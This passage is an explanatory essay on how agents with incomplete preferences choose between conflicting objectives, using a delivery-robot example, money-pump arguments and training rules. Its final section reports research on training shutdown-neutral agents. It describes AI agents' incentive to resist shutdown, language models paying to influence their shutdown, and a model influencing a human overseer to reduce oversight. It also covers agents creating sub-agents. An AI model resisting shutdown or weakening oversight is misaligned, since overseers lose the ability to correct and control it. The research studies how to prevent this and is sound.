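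Thresholds can make preferences circular. Suppose a judge who puts safety first, with a threshold of 1, compares F with two other trips. The first has a speed of 3 and a safety of 2.9, and the second has a speed of 2 and a safety of 3.8. The judge prefers F to the first trip because their safety is close and F is faster, and prefers the first to the second for the same reason. But the second trip is 1.8 points safer than F, so the judge prefers it to F. Hüyük and colleagues point out that such circles can arise in their model but not with a single reward and a threshold. A person may really judge this way, but a robot that compares these trips in pairs then has no best one to choose.

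### One question per objective

A designer can ask which trip was faster and which was safer, instead of which was better overall. For F and S, the two answers differ, so the designer can see the conflict without offering a "can't compare" button. The designer can also put each question to someone who knows the subject. In the robot arm example from *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), ordinary operators can see whether the arm placed an object correctly, but it takes an expert to judge how stable the grip was or how fast the joints will wear out.

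LEMUR trains a separate reward model for each "teacher", who may care about several objectives. Two teachers might weigh speed, jump height and energy use differently, and the robot would then learn a reward with two components, one for each teacher. Answers given under one set of weights reveal only one combination of the objectives, so for each question LEMUR asks the teacher to judge under weights slightly different from her usual ones. The main version of the method requires each teacher's usual weights as an input. Adikari and colleagues report that a version with ordinary reward models, which doesn't need the weights, also learned effective compromises.

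LEMUR then trains a set of policies, each with its own weights on the teachers, and adjusts these weights so that the policies cover the range of available trade-offs. It returns the full set, and each person concerned picks a policy from it. In four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer, LEMUR came closer on both objectives to the performance of a learner given the true rewards than the methods it was compared with.

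Separate questions thus show where a conflict lies but do not resolve it. They take more of people's time, cover only the objectives that the designer thought to name, and can hide a person's overall rankings. For example, the judge who trades speed against safety within limits ranks S++ above F. If the designer asks her only which trip was faster and which was safer, she picks a different trip for each question, and the pair looks incomparable. Also asking which trip she prefers overall would avoid this mistake.

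### Letting a person choose from the undominated policies

Lizotte and Laber designed their method to leave the choice to a person. It eliminates dominated treatments and shows a doctor the rest, with their expected results on each objective. They tried it on data from a trial in which 1,460 patients with schizophrenia started on one of five drugs. The two objectives were relieving symptoms and avoiding weight gain, a serious side effect of many of these drugs.

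An earlier method, based on weighted sums, left an average of 2.26 drugs for each patient. For many patients it left only olanzapine, which did better on symptoms than on weight, and ziprasidone, which did the reverse. The new method, based on Pareto dominance, left an average of 4.14. Part of the increase comes from compromises that weighted sums miss, and part comes from letting patients change their priorities between the first treatment and the next, for example after experiencing side effects.

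Allowing for such changes makes the calculation much harder, because the value of a first drug depends on what the patient and doctor choose later. For one group of patients there were more than 10¹²⁴ possible rules for choosing the second drug. Lizotte and Laber kept only the 1,213 rules that a simple linear formula could produce. The amount of computation can still grow exponentially with the number of decisions, so the method is better suited to problems with a few large decisions than to controlling a robot, which makes thousands of small ones.

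They also wanted to ignore differences too small to matter to a doctor, but this caused the same problem as LORI's thresholds. With a margin of 0.5, a drug scoring (4.9, 4.9) eliminates one scoring (3, 5.2), which eliminates one scoring (1.8, 5.6), but the first does not eliminate the third. Adding the second drug to the list would therefore remove the third. To avoid this, they eliminate a drug only if another is at least as good on both objectives and better by more than the margin on one. A drug that gains a little on one objective and loses a lot on the other stays on the list with a warning.

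Lizotte and Laber argue that when two ways of eliminating drugs are both acceptable, the one that leaves more choice is preferable. This holds as long as the doctor knows something that is not in the data, such as an allergy or how much a patient dreads gaining weight. But a list of four drugs out of five leaves the doctor nearly the whole decision, and the study did not test whether doctors choose better with such a list. A robot at a junction cannot wait for someone to choose, so its owner would have to pick a policy before it sets out.

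### Keeping the present policy

When nobody is available to choose, the robot can keep its current policy unless a new one is better by every admissible standard. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule in 1986 for people who cannot put exact probabilities on events. They keep their present plan unless an alternative is better under every probability they consider reasonable. A robot following such a rule would switch from S to S+, but not from the back lane to the main road, because its judge cannot rank those two policies.

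*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a training method for several users with different rankings. A new policy must be at least as good as the starting policy for every user, under every reward function that fits that user's ranking. To ensure this, the method shifts probability from one outcome to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high as the first.

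The method works just as well for one person with an incomplete ranking. A designer can treat the robot's judge as two users, one who prefers F to S and one who prefers S to F. Suppose roadworks rule out T, and the present policy produces F in 40% of runs, S in 40% and a crash in 20%. The method may turn crashes into F or S, but it may not turn F into S or S into F. It goes through the users in random order and moves as much probability as it can to each one's favourite outcome. Over many rounds, the robot ends up making each trip about 50% of the time.

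Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a plane. Two simulated users both preferred short paths, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain grey regions. The starting policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both tastes. They compared the method with one that maximised a weighted sum of the users' true rewards and with self-play, which rewarded runs for winning pairwise contests. The table shows each user's gain, in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward. It also shows how many of 100 new runs could be paired with 100 old ones so that the user preferred the new run in each pair.

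| Method | Gain, user 1 | Gain, user 2 | Runs paired, user 1 | Runs paired, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play | 1.80 | −0.22 | 100% | 41.0% |
| Stochastic dominance | 0.62 | 0.44 | 100% | 98.8% |

Only the dominance method left both users better off, but it gave the first user a much smaller gain than self-play did. Self-play also had the larger gain on an equal mixture of the two rewards, 1.77 against 1.09, so a designer willing to let one user's gain outweigh another's loss would prefer it. The evidence is limited to one simple environment with no human users.

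The rule favours whatever came first, which is the obvious objection to it. If the robot starts with 70% F, 10% S and 20% crashes, the same training gives about 80% F and 20% S, although the judge's ranking has not changed. Two companies with identical judges could differ indefinitely, one running a fast fleet and the other a slow one, because of how their first robots happened to drive. With a strict standard of dominance, the rule can even keep a terrible policy in place, such as the undominated one that crashes in 89% of runs.

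That extreme case is a fault of the standard more than of the rule, and narrowing the range of utilities would remove it, but the milder cases would remain. There is sometimes good reason to favor a starting policy, for instance when pedestrians have got used to how the robots drive, or when years of operation have shown where they fail. There was also some reason to favor the one in the experiment, since it imitated demonstrations of both tastes. There is no such reason when the starting policy is an accident of early training. A designer who wants to use the rule should therefore have someone approve the first policy before the rule starts to favor it.

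### What each rule asks for and what it assumes

| Rule | What the person supplies | The value judgement it adds | F or S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | a weight for each objective, on agreed scales | speed and safety exchange at a constant rate | F below a safety weight of 0.5, S above it |
| Judging under stated weights | thousands of hypothetical comparisons, then a weight | the same constant rate, chosen at the time of use | as above |
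| Inferred weights | comparisons between policies | options she cannot rank are equally good | depends on the inferred weight |
| Priorities, with safety first | ordinary comparisons | no gain in speed makes up for a large loss of safety | S if the threshold is below 2, F if it is above |
| Separate questions | one answer per objective | only the named objectives matter | undecided |
| A set of undominated policies | the final choice | none beyond the standard of dominance | the person decides |
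| Keeping the present policy | nothing new | the present policy wins unless another dominates it | whichever came first |

Weights and priorities give the most definite results because they supply the missing judgement. They are the right tools if the person trades speed for safety at a steady rate or puts safety first, and her answers can show which fits her better. If she does neither, the designer is deciding for her and should at least record the weight or threshold so that others can object to it.

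The delivery company could sensibly begin with separate questions, which need no trade-off, and then use comparisons between policies to narrow the range of weights the judge accepts. It can look at the average speeds and crash rates of the remaining policies and choose one. Keeping the present policy suits automatic updates to robots already on the road, because nobody is there to choose and an update that no user would regret is worth more than a larger average gain.

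## Can repeated choices between incomparable policies leave the agent worse off?

An agent that accepts any new policy that is not worse than its present one can end up worse off after repeated switches. A designer might adopt this rule because the stricter one, keeping the present policy unless another dominates it, can preserve a bad policy. Suppose the robot makes trip S+ (speed 2.5, safety 4) and gets an offer to switch to F. F is not worse than S+, so the robot accepts. It then gets an offer to switch to S, which is not worse than F, and accepts again. The judge ranks S below S+, so the robot now makes a worse trip than the one it started with.

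Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump, because in the usual version the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) says that Ruth Chang suggested this one in 1997. Arguments that a rational agent must be able to rank everything usually start from it.

### From a possible loss to a forced one

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concedes that this simple version proves little. The robot may swap F for S, but it doesn't have to. If it knows about both offers in advance, it can also protect itself by keeping S+. Gustafsson argues that it must do so, because switching to F could lead to something worse than S+ (trip S) and to nothing better. He then constructs a longer series of offers in which this precaution causes the loss.

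For the robot, the series begins with S++ (speed 3, safety 4). It also uses F−, a slightly slower version of F (speed 3.5, safety 2). The robot knows that it will get up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series, and refusing all four means keeping S++.

| Offer | Trip offered | What the robot does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S+ | accepts | refusing could lead to S, which is worse than S+, and to nothing better |
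| 2 | S | either | S and F are unranked |
| 3 | F | accepts | refusing could lead to F−, which is worse than F, and to nothing better |
| 4 | F− | either | F− and S++ are unranked |

The robot reasons from the bottom of the table to the top. At offer 4 it might take F− or keep S++, so the precaution requires it to take F at offer 3. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to S or F. The robot can foresee this, so the precaution requires it to take S+ instead. It loses half a point of speed and gains nothing in return, although it could have kept S++ by refusing every offer.

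The argument rests on several assumptions besides foresight. One is that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a slightly worse version of one option is still unranked against the other, then a slightly worse version of the other is also unranked against the first. The robot's judge satisfies this. Another is that preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, even if nobody ever makes these offers. The assumption that matters most here is what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which means that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has already turned down. Without this assumption, the robot would have a reason to refuse F− at offer 4, because it has just refused the better trip F.

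### Remembering what the agent turned down

Thornley proposes an extra rule that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. With this rule, the robot refuses S after giving up S+ for F. In the longer series it refuses F− and keeps S++, so refusing offer 3 is no longer risky.

The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if they are transitive and the agent looks ahead. Suppose the rule excludes S because the robot gave up S+, and the only other option is worse than S. By transitivity, that option is also worse than S+. The robot would have foreseen that giving up S+ could only lead to something worse, so it would have kept S+.

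Thornley describes the rule as protection against every possible money pump for completeness. Taken literally, though, the rule depends only on options the robot has already turned down, and at offer 1 it has not turned down any. If the robot expects to take F at offer 3, it may accept S+ at offer 1, because S+ is not worse than F. The loss is therefore still possible, although nothing forces it any more.

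The agent can avoid this problem by choosing a whole plan at the start. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule of this kind, called dynamic strong maximality. The agent compares all the plans open to it, discards any that another plan beats, and picks freely among the rest. If it reconsiders later, it still excludes the plans it discarded. In the series of four offers, S++ beats S+ and S, and F beats F−, so the robot ends up with S++ or F.

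Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit doing so. The agent's preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which it strictly prefers each option to the next. The result extends to uncertain situations if the agent has probabilities for what might happen. The guarantee then applies to the plan's prospects, so bad luck can still leave the agent worse off.

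The guarantee does not cover possibilities that the agent never considered. A robot might choose F and only then learn that refusing it would have led to T. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences can make the same kind of mistake. The guarantee also doesn't cover options the judge has not ranked, so a robot that starts with S++ may finish with F.

Gustafsson discusses a similar reply, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He grants that this would block his argument if rationality required sticking to the plan, but he sees nothing irrational in taking F− at offer 4, because F is gone by then and he regards it as a sunk cost. He may be right about rationality, but a designer only needs the robot to refuse F−, and a list of rejected options is easy to program. Thornley likewise separates what rationality requires from what advanced artificial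 agents will do.

### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. It models such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change. In its example, John and David share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

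John and David can do better by signing a contract. John agrees to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David agrees to allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both, which is the pattern in the small-improvement test.

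An example with a fleet of robots shows how much of this is right. Suppose a company starts half its robots with policy S and half with policy F. It may switch the first half to F and the second half to S+, so it has four plans: switch neither half, only the first, only the second, or both.

| Plan | Resulting trips | Ranking that leads to the same choices |
|---|---|---|
| No robot switches | half S, half F | none |
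| Only robots with S switch | all F | F, S+, S |
| Only robots with F switch | half S, half S+ | S+, S, F |
| All robots switch | half F, half S+ | S+, F, S |

If no robot switches, the company does worse than if all of them do, because it gets S where it could have had S+. No complete ranking that agrees with the judge leads to this plan, since it would have to put S above F and F above S+, and the judge ranks S+ above S. Each of the other three plans is undominated and matches one of the three linear extensions of the judge's order. So Wentworth and Lorell are right, at least in this example, that avoiding waste means acting on a complete ranking. Petersen's rule has the same effect if the company chooses one plan before it knows where each robot starts and keeps to it.

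It is less obvious whether the contract is better for a single robot. A robot that starts with S gets F instead, and one that starts with F gets S+ instead. The judge ranks neither new trip above the one it replaces, so a principle called statewise maximality permits the robot not to prefer the contract. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject this principle and instead compare the chances of each outcome, as the dominance tests for policies do, and by that standard the contract is better.

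Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list its problems. The committee members don't think ahead when they trade, yet they sign a contract for the sake of future trades. They may also disagree about which offers are coming, in which case there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could fill the gaps instead.

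In the online discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that no complete ranking predicts what the agent will do in a new problem. Offered S, S+ and F, it takes either S+ or F, which looks like indifference between them. If F+, a slightly safer version of F, replaces S, an agent that was indifferent between S+ and F would always take F+, but this agent may still take S+.

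The two claims are compatible. A single robot carrying out one plan can look just like a robot with a complete ranking, while a hundred robots that choose their plans separately may not fit any one ranking. This behavior is enough for a company that only wants to avoid waste. But if a company wanted the choice between F and S to stay open until somebody made it, that choice is closed as soon as the robot picks a plan.

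Remembering rejected options can also narrow later choices. If the robot gave up S+ for F and then gets an unexpected offer of S, it must refuse, even though the judge has not ranked F against S. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves a limit on it. If the options fall into classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes, at least one option in each class remains open to free choice. The slow trips S, S+ and S++ and the fast trips F and F− form two such classes. But the proof does not cover the robot's original four trips, because T is ranked against both F and S, which are not ranked against each other.

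### How "not worse" updates can drift downwards

The same problem can arise in training. Gustafsson, Thornley and Petersen write about an agent's choices, not training updates, so this is an inference from their arguments. Suppose a designer judges dominance only by average speed and average safety, and accepts every new policy that the current one does not dominate.

| Policy | Average speed | Average safety | Compared with the previous policy |
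|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Update 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | faster, less safe |
| Update 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | slower, safer |
| Update 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | faster, less safe |
| Update 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | slower, safer |
| Update 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | faster, less safe |
| Update 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | slower, safer |

Each update passes the test, but the starting policy dominates every policy from update 2 onwards, and the robot ends up slow and unsafe.

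Comparing each candidate with all earlier policies prevents this. The starting policy dominates update 2, so the designer rejects the update. The designer needs to store only the policies that no other policy so far has dominated, because dominance is transitive.

This safeguard rules out a new policy that is worse than an earlier one in both speed and safety, but it still allows a large loss of safety in exchange for a small gain in speed. For example, a new policy with a speed of 4.5 and a safety of 0 would pass, because no earlier policy was as fast. To prevent this, the designer has to set a minimum level of safety or require each update to dominate the current policy.

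Drift can also occur when the judge has ranked every policy, if "not worse" only means that a test found no significant loss. If the test can't detect a rise in the crash rate of less than one percentage point, twenty updates could raise the rate by almost twenty points. Testing each candidate against the original policy as well as the latest one would reveal the total rise.

### Training an agent not to care when it is shut down

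Wentworth and Lorell took up their argument because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer. An agent that can achieve more in a longer run has an incentive to stop people from switching it off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025, first posted in 2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues try to remove this incentive. They train an agent to prefer achieving more when it compares runs of the same length, but to have no preference between a short run and a long one.

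The designers build this gap into the agent rather than learning it from a person's judgements, and a person might well prefer a long run that achieves more. Thornley and colleagues also define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one run to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Random choice alone could equally show indifference, but the intended preferences are incomplete because the agent should keep choosing randomly between runs of different lengths even when one of them gets slightly better.

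Their agents move around small grids and collect coins of different values. A run ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The agent repeats the same grid many times without being able to remember its earlier runs. For a coin of value c, it receives the reward

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run in the series, a is how many earlier runs had the same length as this one, and k is the number of possible lengths. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and m is the highest total value the agent could collect in a run of this length.

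Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. If the best short run yields a coin worth 2 and the best long run a coin worth 4, both get a full score before the other factor applies. That factor discourages repeating the same length. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, if an agent has made two short runs, its next reward is multiplied by 0.9 for another short run and by 1.11 for a long one. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in a run of that length.

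They score agents on both parts of this policy. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of its run. *Neutrality* measures how random the agent's choice of run length is, from 0 if it always picks the same length to 1 if it splits evenly between two. The first agents used a simple algorithm that stores its choices in a table, and they learned to be useful and neutral in the grids they trained on.

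Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this behaviour carries over to unfamiliar grids. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, none larger than five cells by five. They then tested the networks on 200 other grids with different designs. A later version of the paper, from June 2026, adds two small language models, which chose among written descriptions of short and long runs. In the table, "without" means that the grid agents were trained with an ordinary reward and the language models were given no extra training.

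| Agent | Usefulness without | Usefulness with | Neutrality without | Neutrality with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The grid agents' choices are less evenly split than their neutrality scores may make them look, since a score of 0.75 in a single grid means choosing one length about 79% of the time. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that these agents were more useful than agents with the ordinary reward, which did better on the training grids but worse on the new ones. The researchers suspect that random choice reduced overfitting.

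Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose run lengths at random would not necessarily resist shutdown at random. In the real world, they say, the agent cannot be sure when shutdown will come, so it chooses between lotteries over run lengths. They argue that, under further conditions, it will not give anything up to change the chances of an early or late shutdown.

For example, suppose an agent would score 10 in a short run and 100 in a long one, and each is equally likely. It could raise the chance of a long run to 90% by giving up 2 points in either case. Its expected score would rise from 55 to 89, so an agent that maximises expected score would give up the points. A neutral agent ignores the change in probability, compares 10 with 8 and 100 with 98, and keeps its points.

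The June version tested the language models on 500 questions of this kind, which differed from their training questions. Training lowered Qwen's average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was each model's most likely answer to more than half the questions. Afterwards, it was Qwen's most likely answer to under 1% of them and Llama's to none. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to reduce oversight. It did so in 91% of cases with an ordinary reward and in 47% with the new one.

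These are large reductions, but the models still gave the unwanted answer a substantial probability. Llama's training also had a broader effect than intended, as the model tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score in both short and long runs. Qwen came closer to the intended pattern. It was nearly indifferent to influencing shutdown when doing so carried no penalty, as the theory predicts. Neutrality therefore gives an agent no reason to leave the off switch alone if interfering carries no penalty.

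Neutrality does not prevent an agent from creating other agents either. In the online discussion of the June version, one of the researchers conceded that an agent with these preferences would create them if doing so seemed useful enough at every run length. He expected people to notice, because the agent would not give up anything to hide it.
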